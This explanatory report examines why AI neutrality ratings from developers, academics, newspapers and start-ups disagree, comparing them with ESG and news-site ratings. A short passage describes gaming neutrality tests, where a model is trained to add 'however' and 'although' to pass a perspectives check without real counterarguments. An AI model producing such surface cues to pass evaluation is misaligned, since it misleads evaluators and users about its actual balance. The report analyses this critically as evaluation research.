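# Third-party ratings of AI neutrality: disagreement, gaming and the design of raters

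## What is a neutrality rating of an AI model, and who issues one?

A neutrality rating is a published score or rank for how fairly an AI model treats competing political or moral viewpoints. The rated models are the large language models that power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Millions of people now ask these chatbots about the news, policy and sometimes how to vote. By 2023 a few researchers and hobbyists were charting the models' political leanings. Since the autumn of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published tests of their own models, a start-up and the Washington Post have compared the leading chatbots, and a Swedish university has compared six models with the positions of Sweden's parliamentary parties.

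The rater is whoever designs, runs and publishes the rating. A third-party rater neither develops nor buys the model. People who favour third-party ratings hope that publicity will push developers to treat political opponents more fairly. That effect would depend first on what the scores measure.

### Where a model's politics come from

Viewpoint behaviour is what a model does on contested questions: which sides it presents, endorses, refuses or argues for, and how well. It develops in stages, which Schaul (2026) describes in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, the Washington Post's test. Developers first choose an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and train a model on it. They then hire people to score the model's answers and train it further toward the answers that score well. Finally, they write system instructions, which the model receives before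 every conversation. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, found milder leanings in models that had been through only the first stage than in finished chatbots. This suggests the later stages matter a good deal, though the unfinished models often answer too incoherently to be measured well.

The same model can also answer the same question differently when asked again. It computes a probability for each possible next word, and the software usually picks a word at random according to those probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. So a model that is balanced on average can still give a user a slanted answer. Raters therefore ask each question several times, and every rating is an estimate from a sample of answers. The Post asked each question five times. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports asking each question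 three times, and Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing social network Gab, changed its answer on 42.5% of 80 questions.

### What counts as neutral

In *Introducing NewsBench*, the commercial evaluator Forum AI describes its own test of four chatbots. It gave each chatbot two opposite prompts about voter ID laws, which require people to show identification before they vote. One prompt stated that such laws protect democracy, and the other that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with whichever statement it received. Grok took the right-wing position both times. Claude and Gemini discussed each statement without endorsing it, and Forum AI passed only those two. A rater with another definition of neutrality could have marked the same answers differently.

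On the plainest definition, a neutral model expresses no opinion. Asked whether voter ID laws are a good idea, it may describe the debate but gives no verdict. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists political opinions voiced as the model's own among five kinds of bias. A model could meet this standard by declining every political question, and OpenAI closes that route by counting unjustified refusals as bias too. (The other three kinds are dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, and covering only one side of a question that has several.)

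Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gives priority to equal help. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) judges even-handedness by comparing responses to a pair of opposing requests. If one user wants a persuasive essay for voter ID laws and another wants one against, the two essays should show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly, but each essay may be entirely one-sided. ChatGPT's flip-flop might well have passed by this measure, provided that ChatGPT agreed as helpfully the second time as the first.

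A reader who receives only one of those essays gets half the argument, so other raters want both sides in every answer. Schaul sorted the answers to the Post's questions by whether they contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. Under this rule, the essay for voter ID fails unless it also gives the case against. Anthropic measures this separately from even-handedness. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, but only 46% of its answers acknowledged opposing views. The rule is awkward when one side has few good arguments. For example, Gemini gave arguments both ways when the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources.

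Some academics propose that the public should judge neutrality. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, argues in *AI’s Political Architecture* that contested political questions have no objectively unbiased answer, so a rater should ask Democrats, Republicans and independents whether they perceive a slant. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines neutrality by how much each side approves of an answer. For a question about voter ID laws, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the average approval, from 0 to 1, among people who favour the laws and people who oppose them. The method first excludes every answer for which some alternative pleases one group more without pleasing the other less. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, and the neutral answer is the one with the smallest gap, $|s_1 - s_2|$. A refusal that both groups dislike equally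 has no gap, but it is excluded if some other answer pleases both groups more. Across the 20 American issues in the paper's survey, an answer with one short paragraph for each side averaged 0.68 approval from the more conservative side and 0.69 from the more liberal one. An answer that argued the conservative case averaged 0.74 and 0.48 respectively.

The last definition of neutrality is accuracy, even where it favours one side. This differs from approval because people can approve of an answer that is wrong. Whether it is fair to require voters to show identification is a question of values. How often people vote under someone else's name, and how many eligible voters an ID rule keeps from voting, are questions of evidence, and a true answer may help one party. Rozado wants models to be accurate on facts and neutral on lawful opinions about values. *AI's Political Architecture* emphasises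 public perception, but Hall agrees that a model should say so when the evidence is overwhelming. Hall also concedes in Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, that users may mistake a correct answer for a slanted one. Somebody has to decide which questions the evidence has settled, and political rivals have an interest in controlling that decision.

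### Why full neutrality is out of reach

Fisher, Appel and colleagues, in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), argue on philosophical and technical grounds that no model could be completely neutral. Philosophically, the moderate views between left and right are political positions too, and staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares. Nor could anyone confirm that a model was neutral, because they would have to judge it by outcomes, which nobody can foresee, or by motives, which nobody can inspect. On the technical side, people with opinions write the training text and score the answers, and the randomness of the output means that even a model without an average lean will sometimes produce a biased reply.

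The philosopher John Rawls distinguished several senses in which a state might be neutral. *Procedural* neutrality concerns how the state justifies its decisions. Neutrality of *aim* concerns whether it intends to favour a way of life, and neutrality of *effect* concerns whether some ways of life in fact gain followers. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) interprets Rawls as holding that no institution can achieve all three at once, and that neutrality of effect is unattainable even on its own.

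The argument applies most strongly to raters who claim to have located the political centre. It applies less to Anthropic's kind of test, because a rater can check whether two essays match in depth without knowing where the centre is. Fisher and colleagues allow that some narrower forms of neutrality may be possible, and they adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees.

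They propose eight approximations of neutrality. Four apply to a single answer: the model can refuse, avoid the question by offering related information, present all reasonable viewpoints, or take a side and label the answer as biased. Three apply to a whole system: it can treat every user alike, it can mirror each user's own leaning, or its developer can publish the system's leanings. A system can hardly do the first two together. The eighth applies to the whole market, where models with different leanings balance one another.

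The most practical proposal for raters is the "Political Nutrition Label" suggested by Fisher and colleagues. It would break down a model's leanings by type, such as economic and social, and name their likely sources, with separate labels for different countries. They prefer this to a contest for first place on a benchmark. They also point out that a market of openly different models works only if people know how each one leans. This supports having raters, but ones who describe models more than they rank them.

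### Who the raters are

Anyone with a list of questions and access to the models can issue a rating, and those who do have different things to gain.

- Developers test their own models and sometimes their rivals', and a good score helps them with customers and officials. Anthropic published its results, Fortune (2025) noted, as the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI".
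- Academics gain publications, grants and public attention. They produce one-off studies such as Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), and standing dashboards such as the one in Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).
- Newspapers gain readers and a reputation for holding technology companies to account.
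- Commercial evaluators gain business if companies and the public come to want the kind of testing they offer. Forum AI's chief executive, Campbell Brown, is a former head of news partnerships at Meta, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).
- Campaign groups and think tanks gain evidence for policies they want. Rozado wrote for the Manhattan Institute, whose stated mission includes advancing individual liberty and economic opportunity.
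- Automated trackers put the same questions to models again and again, and gain traffic and subscribers. Maxim Lott, a television producer, built one that quizzes models every day; Trakkr's *Political bias in AI* plots each model as a cloud of its many answers.
- Governments gain leverage over how models talk about politics, above all when they are also large customers, as the US government is.

Raters with a stake in the result don't always favor their own company or partner. Anthropic's test put Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 between one and three points above Anthropic's own models. The Post, which disclosed a content partnership with OpenAI, found OpenAI's model the most skewed of those it tested. Hall still objects to developers grading their own models, because a model may miss biases that it shares with the answers it is scoring, models' ratings of slant often differ from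 those of ordinary Americans reading the same answers, and the public is unlikely to trust the scores anyway. Academics also have ties to AI developers. Hall discloses paid advisory work for Meta, on unrelated matters, and Stray and colleagues acknowledge a Google research grant.

### From score to conduct

Lott's website gives the theory of change in its simplest form. Users learn how the models lean and switch to better ones, and developers who see their model drifting correct it. *LLM Civic Discourse*, a primer for researchers, adds the businesses that choose a model to build into their own products. Put in order, the chain runs:

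test → score → publication → reaction of users or buyers → change by the developer

The process can fail at any step. Raters may disagree about the same model, which is called *rating divergence* and leaves the developer with no clear idea what to fix. They can differ in scope, or what they count, as some penalise refusals and others ignore them. They can also differ in measurement. Two raters who both count slant may detect it differently, one with human judges and the other with a grader model (an AI model that scores other models' answers against written instructions). Finally, they can differ in weight, or how much each part counts in the total. Anthropic averages all its topic pairs equally, but concedes that an ideal test might give more weight to the topics that matter most to the public.

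A developer can't stop a newspaper from testing its public chatbot, but it decides which result appears in the launch announcement. *Rating shopping* means seeking several ratings and using or publishing only the most favourable.

*Gaming* means raising a score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. Anthropic's check for opposing perspectives is based partly on whether a response contains "however" and "although" statements. A developer could, in principle, train a model to add such words to its essay on voter ID without adding a decent counterargument. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. Neutrality tests are already targets. Stray and colleagues report that AI companies have been tuning their models against them since July 2025, when the White House demanded "ideologically neutral" AI from contractors.

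Brookings complains that the developers' own tests are too opaque for outsiders to tell whether a company could game them. That criticism seems fair in OpenAI's case, since it described its roughly 500 questions without offering a way to reproduce the results, but less so in the case of Anthropic, which released its dataset and grading instructions.

Users may not react to a rating, or may react the wrong way. Lott hopes that people will switch to less biased models "or to AIs with philosophies closer to their own", but the second kind of switching rewards slant. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which people preferred models that reinforced their views. In Hall's survey, by contrast, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher marks to answers that seemed unslanted. Stray and colleagues' results fall between these. Replacing an answer on the reader's own side with a balanced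 one lowered approval by less than 10% on average, but by 26% among conservatives on abortion. All of these survey figures come from people grading short answers, and none show anyone switching chatbots.

The last link is technically the easiest. Harrison reports that instructing a model to be neutral made its answers look less biased to users. Such an easy fix is worthwhile only if it changes the answers users get every day, rather than just those that raters collect. In July 2025 Elon Musk disliked Grok's answer to a question about the biggest threat to Western civilisation, promised to fix it by morning, and released a version with a different answer the next day. When Brookings tested Grok that autumn, the model had moved right on one political quiz but still came out as an "establishment liberal" on another.

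### ESG ratings and eco-labels as a guide

Neutrality ratings are too new to have much of a record, but older rating markets, such as those for ESG ratings and eco-labels, do. An ESG rating scores a company's environmental, social and governance performance, mainly for investors. An eco-label certifies that a product meets an environmental standard. Both assess a quality that has many parts, that people define differently, and that the buyer can't see. For example, an investor can't watch how a mining company treats its workers on another continent, and a shopper can't tell from a fillet how the fish was caught.

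Even-handedness is similarly hard for users to see. Someone who asks for an essay against voter ID laws can judge that essay, but doesn't see the one the same model wrote for someone who supports the laws. Ordinary users have no reason to collect both and compare them. The older markets are therefore a sensible place to learn what happens when buyers rely on someone else's score for a quality they can't easily check.

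The comparison is weaker on access. ESG raters depend heavily on what companies disclose, and they can't rerun a company's year to check its account. Anyone can question a model repeatedly, at low cost and without the developer's cooperation. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology gave six models 77 writing tasks on 107 political issues and collected just over 148,000 texts, or three for each combination of model, task and issue. Judging the answers can cost far more than collecting them, though. Stray and colleagues recruited 7,434 people to rate 1,600 answers, and Hall told Harrison that surveys on that scale were too expensive to run regularly.

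Models also change much faster than mines or fisheries. Brookings found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more quiz questions than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, and *LLM Civic Discourse* cites evidence that developers change how their models handle political topics without announcing it. A rating can therefore be out of date before most of its readers see it. A developer could also respond to a bad score within days, which no mining company can do.

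## Why do ESG ratings of the same company disagree?

Investors have been able to buy ratings of companies' social and environmental conduct since the 1980s, and the raters still disagree about which companies behave well. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six prominent raters: KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. It used their 2014 ratings of the 924 companies that all six covered.

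Across the 15 possible pairs of raters, the correlation between scores averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. A correlation of 1 would mean that two raters' scores rose and fell in perfect step, and 0 that they were unrelated. The raters agreed least about governance (0.30 on average) and most about the environment (0.53). A company in Sustainalytics' top tenth could score below average with another rater.

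Credit ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to default, correlate at about 0.99 between agencies. Berg and colleagues calculated this figure by converting letter grades from a 1998 study into numbers, so it is a rough benchmark. Credit raters have an easier job because they all try to predict the same event. Pfaff and Utermarck (2026) point out in *The evolving landscape of ESG ratings and data products* that later defaults also show how well credit raters did. No comparable event shows that a company was less sustainable than its rating implied.

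### Splitting the disagreement into three parts

Like neutrality ratings, ESG ratings can differ in scope, measurement or weight. Two raters differ in measurement, for example, if one judges labour practices by staff turnover and the other by court cases over labour disputes.

Separating the three sources of disagreement took a lot of work because the raters organise their data in incompatible ways. Moody's used 38 indicators, while Refinitiv used 282. Berg and colleagues sorted all 709 indicators from the six raters into 64 categories by subject. The water category, for example, included Refinitiv's indicators on discharge, recycling and water use, and Sustainalytics' indicators on water intensity and water management programmes. Within each category, they averaged each rater's indicators to get one score per company. Indicators with no counterpart at any other rater stayed separate.

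For each rater, the researchers then used a regression to find the non-negative weights that best reproduced its overall ratings from its category scores. The fit was good, with the weights explaining between 79% (for MSCI) and 99% (for KLD) of the variation in the ratings.

In an invented example of the next step, raters A and B both assess a mining company on water and labour, but only B assesses lobbying. Scores are in points above or below the average company.

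| Category | A's score | A's weight | B's score | B's weight | Shared weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | +20 | 0.6 | −10 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Labour | +10 | 0.4 | +10 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Lobbying | none | none | −20 | 0.2 | none |

A's rating is (20 × 0.6) + (10 × 0.4) = 16. B's is (−10 × 0.4) + (10 × 0.4) + (−20 × 0.2) = −4, which is 20 points lower.

Lobbying takes 4 points off B's rating and has no effect on A's, so scope accounts for 4 points of the gap. To isolate measurement, we apply the same weights to both raters' scores in the categories they share. In the study, these weights come from a single regression fitted to both raters. A and B agree about labour but are 30 points apart on water, which has a shared weight of 0.5, so measurement accounts for 30 × 0.5 = 15 points. Weight accounts for the remaining point, because A's heavier weight on water raises its rating by 2 and B's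 lighter weight raises B's by 1.

In symbols, let $E$ be the part of a rating that comes from categories only that rater covers, $C$ its scores in the common categories, $w$ its weights and $w^*$ the shared weights. Then

$$R_a-R_b=\underbrace{(E_a-E_b)}_{\text{scope}}+\underbrace{(C_a-C_b)\cdot w^*}_{\text{measurement}}+\underbrace{C_a\cdot(w_a-w^*)-C_b\cdot(w_b-w^*)}_{\text{weight}}$$

Across hundreds of companies, the gap is positive for some and negative for others, so the researchers summarised it by its variance. If $\Delta$ is the total gap, the share due to scope is $\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta,\Delta_{\text{scope}})/\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$, and the shares due to measurement and weight are calculated the same way. The three shares add up to 100%. A share can be negative if that source of disagreement tends to offset the others.

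Averaged over the 15 pairs of raters, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%, but these shares varied a good deal from pair to pair. Moody's and Refinitiv differed mostly in measurement (79%). KLD and MSCI differed mostly in scope (81%), probably because MSCI owns KLD and the two draw on similar data. Scope outweighed measurement in every pair that included MSCI, the only rater that also scores how exposed each company is to each issue.

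The small share for weight looks solid, because it stayed small when the researchers tried a different statistical method. Under that method, however, scope mattered as much as measurement. The boundary between scope and measurement also depends on how broad the categories are. Staff turnover and court cases, for example, are arguably two different things rather than two measurements of labour practices. Had the researchers matched only identical indicators, they would have found no overlap and attributed all the disagreement to scope.

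Still, some of the measurement disagreement is hard to explain that way. Whether the same person serves as chief executive and chair of the board is public record, yet the raters' scores on it had a correlation of only 0.59. On lobbying, companies that scored well with Sustainalytics tended to score badly with Moody's.

### The rater effect

Part of the disagreement follows a pattern, though careless data entry might explain some of the rest. A rater that gave a company a good score in one category tended to give it good scores in the others. Berg and colleagues call this the *rater effect*, which psychologists know as the halo effect.

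The researchers estimated the size of the rater effect by checking how much more of the variation in category scores they could explain once they knew which rater gave the score. The company and category alone explained 47%. Adding the rater raised that to 62%, so the rater effect accounts for 15% of the variation.

The study does not establish the cause. Raters may assign analysts to companies instead of topics, so that an analyst who admires a company marks it generously on every topic. S&P Global also told the researchers that some raters won't give a good score on any question a company leaves blank, whatever the company does. A company that doesn't answer questionnaires would then score badly with those raters on every topic. Commercial incentives might contribute too, though rating shopping is an unlikely cause because investors, rather than the rated companies, mostly pay for ESG ratings.

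The rater effect makes averaging several raters' scores a less effective remedy for their disagreement. Averaging works best when errors are random and cancel out, and less well when each rater has settled opinions about particular companies.

### Why agreeing on weights would change little

Raters have different priorities, but they would still disagree if they published their weights or adopted common ones. KLD gave most weight to climate risk management, product safety and pay, whereas Moody's favoured diversity, environmental policy and labour practices. Aligning the weights would remove only about 6% of the disagreement, which in the invented example would cut the gap from 20 points to 19.

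The rater effect probably helps explain why such different priorities matter so little. If a rater gives a company similar marks in every category, the weights have little effect on the total. For S&P Global, a tenth of the categories explained 75% of the variation in its ratings.

Aligning scope would do more, but raters would have to drop every category that some of them don't cover, and they would still disagree about the rest. So Berg and colleagues concentrate on measurement. They want companies to disclose data in a standard form and raters to explain how they turn it into scores. They also suggest that regulators make raters map their indicators to a common list of categories, so that investors can see where two ratings differ. If neutrality raters resemble ESG raters, arguing about how heavily to penalise a refusal won't resolve much while they still disagree about which answers are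 slanted.

### What the disagreement costs

*Aggregate Confusion* predicts several harms from this disagreement but does not test them. Companies get mixed signals about which improvements the market will reward, so they may invest less in improving. Share prices are less likely to reflect ESG performance, since investors who follow different raters favour different companies. A board that ties the chief executive's pay to one rating may improve that score but little else.

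A later project, described in *The Signal in the Noise* (Berg, Jay and colleagues, 2023), tested the claim about share prices. The researchers used the scores of up to seven other raters to predict one rater's score, then compared stock returns with the predicted score instead of the original. This largely removes mistakes that only one rater makes, because the other raters' scores can't predict them. After this correction, the estimated relationship between ESG scores and stock returns more than doubled, and the researchers concluded that noise made up over 60% of a score.

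This supports the idea that disagreement hides useful information from investors. But the method can't remove mistakes that the raters share, as when they all believe the same misleading company report. The evidence is also about investors rather than companies, so it doesn't show whether mixed signals make companies put less effort into improving.

### When disagreement is useful

Azarmsa and Shapiro, in *The Market for ESG Ratings*, argue that disagreement can be a sign of a healthy market. They model an investor who is considering a project and cares about two unrelated qualities, such as pollution and the treatment of workers. Two raters with limited effort sell information about these qualities. A rater that specialises in one quality learns the truth about it. A rater that covers both recognises good performance in each only half the time.

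The investor learns most if one rater studies pollution and the other studies the treatment of workers. Because these qualities are unrelated, the ratings will be too. The market then gives the investor complete information, but it would seem to be failing to anyone who judged it by the correlation between its ratings.

Competition can prevent raters from dividing the work in this way. In the paper's worked example, each quality is equally likely to be good or bad. The project earns 120, and its ESG performance adds 100 to its value for the investor if both qualities are good and subtracts 200 if either is bad. One favourable rating is enough to make the investment worthwhile on average, so a specialist's rating is worth 35 on its own, and the raters specialise.

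Now suppose the investor cares three times as much about ESG. The possible ESG payoffs become 300 and −600, and a good report on pollution alone no longer justifies investing:

$$\tfrac12(120+300)+\tfrac12(120-600)=-30$$

A specialist's rating is now worthless by itself. Both raters therefore cover both qualities, so that each has a rating it could sell alone, and they duplicate much of each other's work. Together their ratings are worth about 59 to the investor, compared with 105 if they had specialised. The investor who cares more about ESG gets poorer information as a result.

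The argument is a good reason not to treat low correlation as proof of bad ratings. It does not justify all disagreement, since some comes from noisy measurement, as Azarmsa and Shapiro accept. They suggest that the 38% of disagreement that Berg and colleagues attributed to scope could reflect useful specialisation. In an extension of their model, there is also a benefit when raters measure the same quality with different data.

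The model assumes that raters tell the truth and publish a separate score for each quality. Someone who sees only two conflicting totals can't tell whether the raters examined different things or one of them made a mistake. Real raters also specialise less than you might expect from the argument. CDP concentrates on the environment, and ISS has a reputation for its governance scores, but most ESG raters cover all three areas.

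The researchers who documented the disagreement don't want to abolish it either. *The Signal in the Noise* warns that standard ratings would lock in an imperfect measure, let companies manipulate it and discourage anyone from developing a better one. There is also no correct set of weights to standardise, since some people care most about the climate and others about discrimination or poverty. Existing ESG ratings behave much like weighted sums, which allow trades that many people would find offensive. For example, one can calculate how much more carbon dioxide a company could emit without changing its score if it added a woman to its board.

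### The market in 2025 and 2026

More recent evidence suggests that raters still measure companies very differently. The OECD's *Behind ESG ratings* (2025) examined more than 2,000 metrics from eight major rating products. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, one product used 28 times as many corporate governance metrics as another, and the number of metrics for greenhouse gas emissions ranged from 1 to 47. Mirova also reports that 68% of the metrics covered policies and activities that companies reported themselves, while only 30% covered results such as emissions or accidents. For labour and human rights, the self-reported share was above 80%, according to Electronics Watch's *The limitations of ESG data* (2025). The OECD did not study how raters combine the metrics, so its figures don't show how far the final ratings diverge.

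ESG raters have different purposes. MSCI measures how well a company can withstand environmental and social risks to its own finances. Some of its competitors also consider the harm the company does to others. A polluter that is well protected against those financial risks could reasonably get a high rating on the first basis and a low one on the second.

Raters also compare the same company with different peers. Most grade it against others in its industry, so a good rating for an oil company may mean only that it is better than other oil companies. *Peer Group Matters* (2026) finds that raters disagree about whole industries roughly as much as they do about individual companies.

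Large investors have adapted to this disagreement. In October 2025 the International Capital Market Association, a trade body, surveyed 14 of them, which together manage about $28 trillion. Pfaff and Utermarck report that they used about six providers each, whereas investors typically rely on two or three credit rating agencies. Most also produced their own ESG scores, largely from data they had bought. Seven wanted rating methods to converge, four thought it enough for raters to be more open about their methods, and three valued the differences because they prompted further analysis. The sample is small, and few chatbot users could hire analysts to reconcile six ratings, as these investors do.

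Ratings can also converge because raters leave the market. ERM's *Rate the Raters* (2025) reports that Moody's has discontinued its own ESG scores and now uses MSCI's, under an agreement announced in July 2024. A comparison of the two would now show perfect agreement without any improvement in measurement.

### Why news raters agree more

Ratings of news websites can agree more closely than ESG ratings do. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings from professional fact-checkers, academic researchers and organisations such as NewsGuard, which rates the credibility of news sites. The sets judged qualities such as accuracy, transparency and bias. The correlations between them ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. The weakest were no better than those between ESG raters, but the strongest were well above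 any that Berg and colleagues found.

One likely reason is that journalists broadly agree on what good practice looks like, and outsiders can check much of it. According to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, NewsGuard's criteria include whether a site publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. News raters, like neutrality raters, can also examine the product itself rather than rely on a company's account of its own policies.

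The wide range of websites also helps the raters agree. It runs from Reuters to Natural News, which several of the raters scored close to zero. Ranking those two correctly takes little skill. ESG raters mostly compare large companies that are much more alike.

Some of the agreement means less than it seems to, because the six sources were not fully independent. The Iffy index, a list of unreliable sites, is made up of sites that received low ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, another of the six. A third source combined several existing lists of problematic sites.

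News raters also agree more on how sites rank than on what scores they deserve. NewsGuard advises caution about any site that scores below 60 out of 100. On an equivalent scale, 80% of the sites rated by one group of fact-checkers fell below that line, compared with 29% of those rated by Ad Fontes Media, an organisation that scores news for reliability and bias. Much of that difference arises because the fact-checkers' list included many fake or highly partisan sites.

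But raters can disagree widely about the same site, particularly when it has strong political views. On a scale from 0 to 1, Common Dreams, a progressive news site, received 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check, 0.60 from Ad Fontes and 0.03 from the fact-checkers. Unlike the other two, the fact-checkers were rating how much they trusted the site.

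## Why do neutrality ratings of the same AI model disagree?

Neutrality raters can all question the same model directly, which ESG raters can't do with a company, but neutrality ratings still conflict. In 2026, Grok 4.3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came first of five models in one neutrality test. In another test, of six models, it wrote balanced texts on fewer issues than any other model. Both raters used the same version of Grok, so the conflict probably comes from the tests.

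### What the raters ask and how they score it

Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* describes a test with 1,350 pairs of opposing requests, made by combining 150 American political topics with nine kinds of task, such as writing a persuasive essay or telling a funny story. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades each pair of answers by assigning probabilities to three options: the first answer is better, the second is better, or the two are similarly helpful. A pair passes if the third option's probability is above 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Meta's Llama 4 on 66%.

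OpenAI tests its models with a question on each of 100 topics, worded in five ways from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. One question about the Mexican border calls American policy "racist border militarization", and another describes immigration as an invasion. GPT-5 Thinking marks each answer for five kinds of bias and gives it an overall score from 0 (no bias) to 1. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, and scores about 30% lower for the GPT-5 models than for their predecessors. It published no scores for its competitors, so its test can't confirm or contradict anyone else's ranking.

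Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They showed the anonymised answers side by side to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgements of their slant. Harrison reports that people saw nearly all the models as leaning left on 18 of the questions. They saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted, followed by xAI's, and Google's as the least. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was about four times that of Google's.

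The Washington Post reused the panel's questions in June 2026, but told the models to answer in no more than 30 words. A reporter then sorted the answers by hand. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the versions tested, and Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the full results:

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Only right-leaning arguments | Both |
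|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |

NewsBench, which Forum AI launched a month earlier, is much larger. Forum AI put 3,136 prompts about the news to four chatbots, and AI judges calibrated against a panel of experts checked the answers for accuracy, neutrality and the quality of their sources. Almost a quarter of the answers failed on neutrality. ChatGPT's failures leaned left 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13 times and Gemini's 5 times. Grok's leaned right 4 times as often as left. These ratios describe the direction of each chatbot's failures, not their number.

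The start-up Vetto tests whether a model stays neutral in a long argument. Another AI model plays a user with strong opinions and keeps up the pressure for 26 to 30 messages. Four AI judges then decide by majority whether the tested model met up to 11 criteria, such as declining to take a side and keeping its position when the user has only become more insistent. Grok 4.3 met 72% of the criteria, Claude Opus 4.8 57%, Claude Fable 5 55%, GPT-5.5 34% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30%.

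*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), the Swedish study that Chalmers publicised in October 2026, took most of its 107 issues from online quizzes that match Swedish voters with parties. Each of its 77 writing tasks had three versions: a neutral request, a request to argue that the proposal is a good idea, and a request to argue that it is a bad one.

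### A worked example

One of the 107 proposals is that Sweden should introduce a third legal gender. Grok wrote 77 texts in response to the neutral wording, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the grader model, sorted them as follows.

| Label | Texts | Points each |
|---|---|---|
| Only in favour | 11 | +2 |
| Mostly in favour | 1 | +1 |
| Neutral or ambivalent | 25 | 0 |
| Mostly against | 17 | −1 |
| Only against | 20 | −2 |
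| Refusal | 3 | not counted |

Grok's position is the average over the 74 texts that were not refusals:

$$\frac{2(11)+1(1)-1(17)-2(20)}{74}=\frac{-34}{74}\approx-0.46$$

The other five models averaged +0.83, so Grok was clearly more conservative on this issue. Its position was 0.54 away from that of the Liberals, who somewhat opposed the proposal (−1). It was 1.54 away from the Social Democrats and three parties of the right, which were firmly against (−2), and 2.46 away from the three parties firmly in favour (+2).

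Other raters could score the same 77 texts quite differently. The Post counts an answer as balanced if it contains both sides, however lopsided it is. Up to 43 of the texts (56%) would pass under that rule, since only the 31 wholly one-sided texts and the three refusals clearly fail. Anthropic's method would compare what Grok wrote when asked to argue for a third gender with what it wrote when asked to argue against one, and would use none of the 77 texts.

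The "neutral" wording is also less neutral than it sounds. One example that Bruinsma and colleagues give is a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which many people would read as a request for the case in favour. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 issues, although the proposals included lowering taxes, taxing the rich more and leaving the European Union. So the results partly measure how readily each model goes along with a request. Grok wrote mostly neutral texts on only 9 issues and wholly supportive ones on 50. For GPT the figures were 77 and 2. (Grok's 37 opposing texts on a third gender are more telling for this reason, because the wording invited it to agree.)

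The scoring also affects the comparison with parties. All six models came out closest to the Social Democrats, though none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. Parties could score −2, −1, +1 or +2 but never 0, so a model that was neutral on everything would come out closest to the party with the mildest positions, whatever that party believed.

### Do the rankings agree?

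The next table ranks the four companies that most of the raters covered, with 1 as the most neutral. Some raters did not publish rankings, so the table ranks the companies by those raters' figures. The NewsBench ranking is based on how lopsided the failures were.

| Test and measure | Google | xAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, even-handed pairs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| User panel, perceived slant | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
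| NewsBench, lopsidedness of failures | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Washington Post, fewest left-only answers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Washington Post, most answers with both sides | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Vetto, criteria met in long arguments | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bruinsma and colleagues, issues with mostly neutral texts | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Anthropic's order matches the Post's if the Post's models are ranked by their share of left-only answers. This is weak evidence that the two tests detect the same thing. Four companies can be ranked in 24 ways, so two unrelated tests would match once in 24 tries. The middle of the order is also close to a tie in both tests. Grok 4 beat Claude Opus 4.1 by one percentage point in Anthropic's test, and Grok 4.3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 by one answer out of 30 in the Post's (40% is 12 answers and 43% is 13). If we call those ties, the tests agree only that Google came first and OpenAI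 last, which would happen by chance once in 12 tries. The raters also tested different versions of every model, seven months apart.

Ranking the Post's models by how often they gave both sides produces the same order as the user panel's. This agreement is less surprising, because the Post took its questions from the panel.

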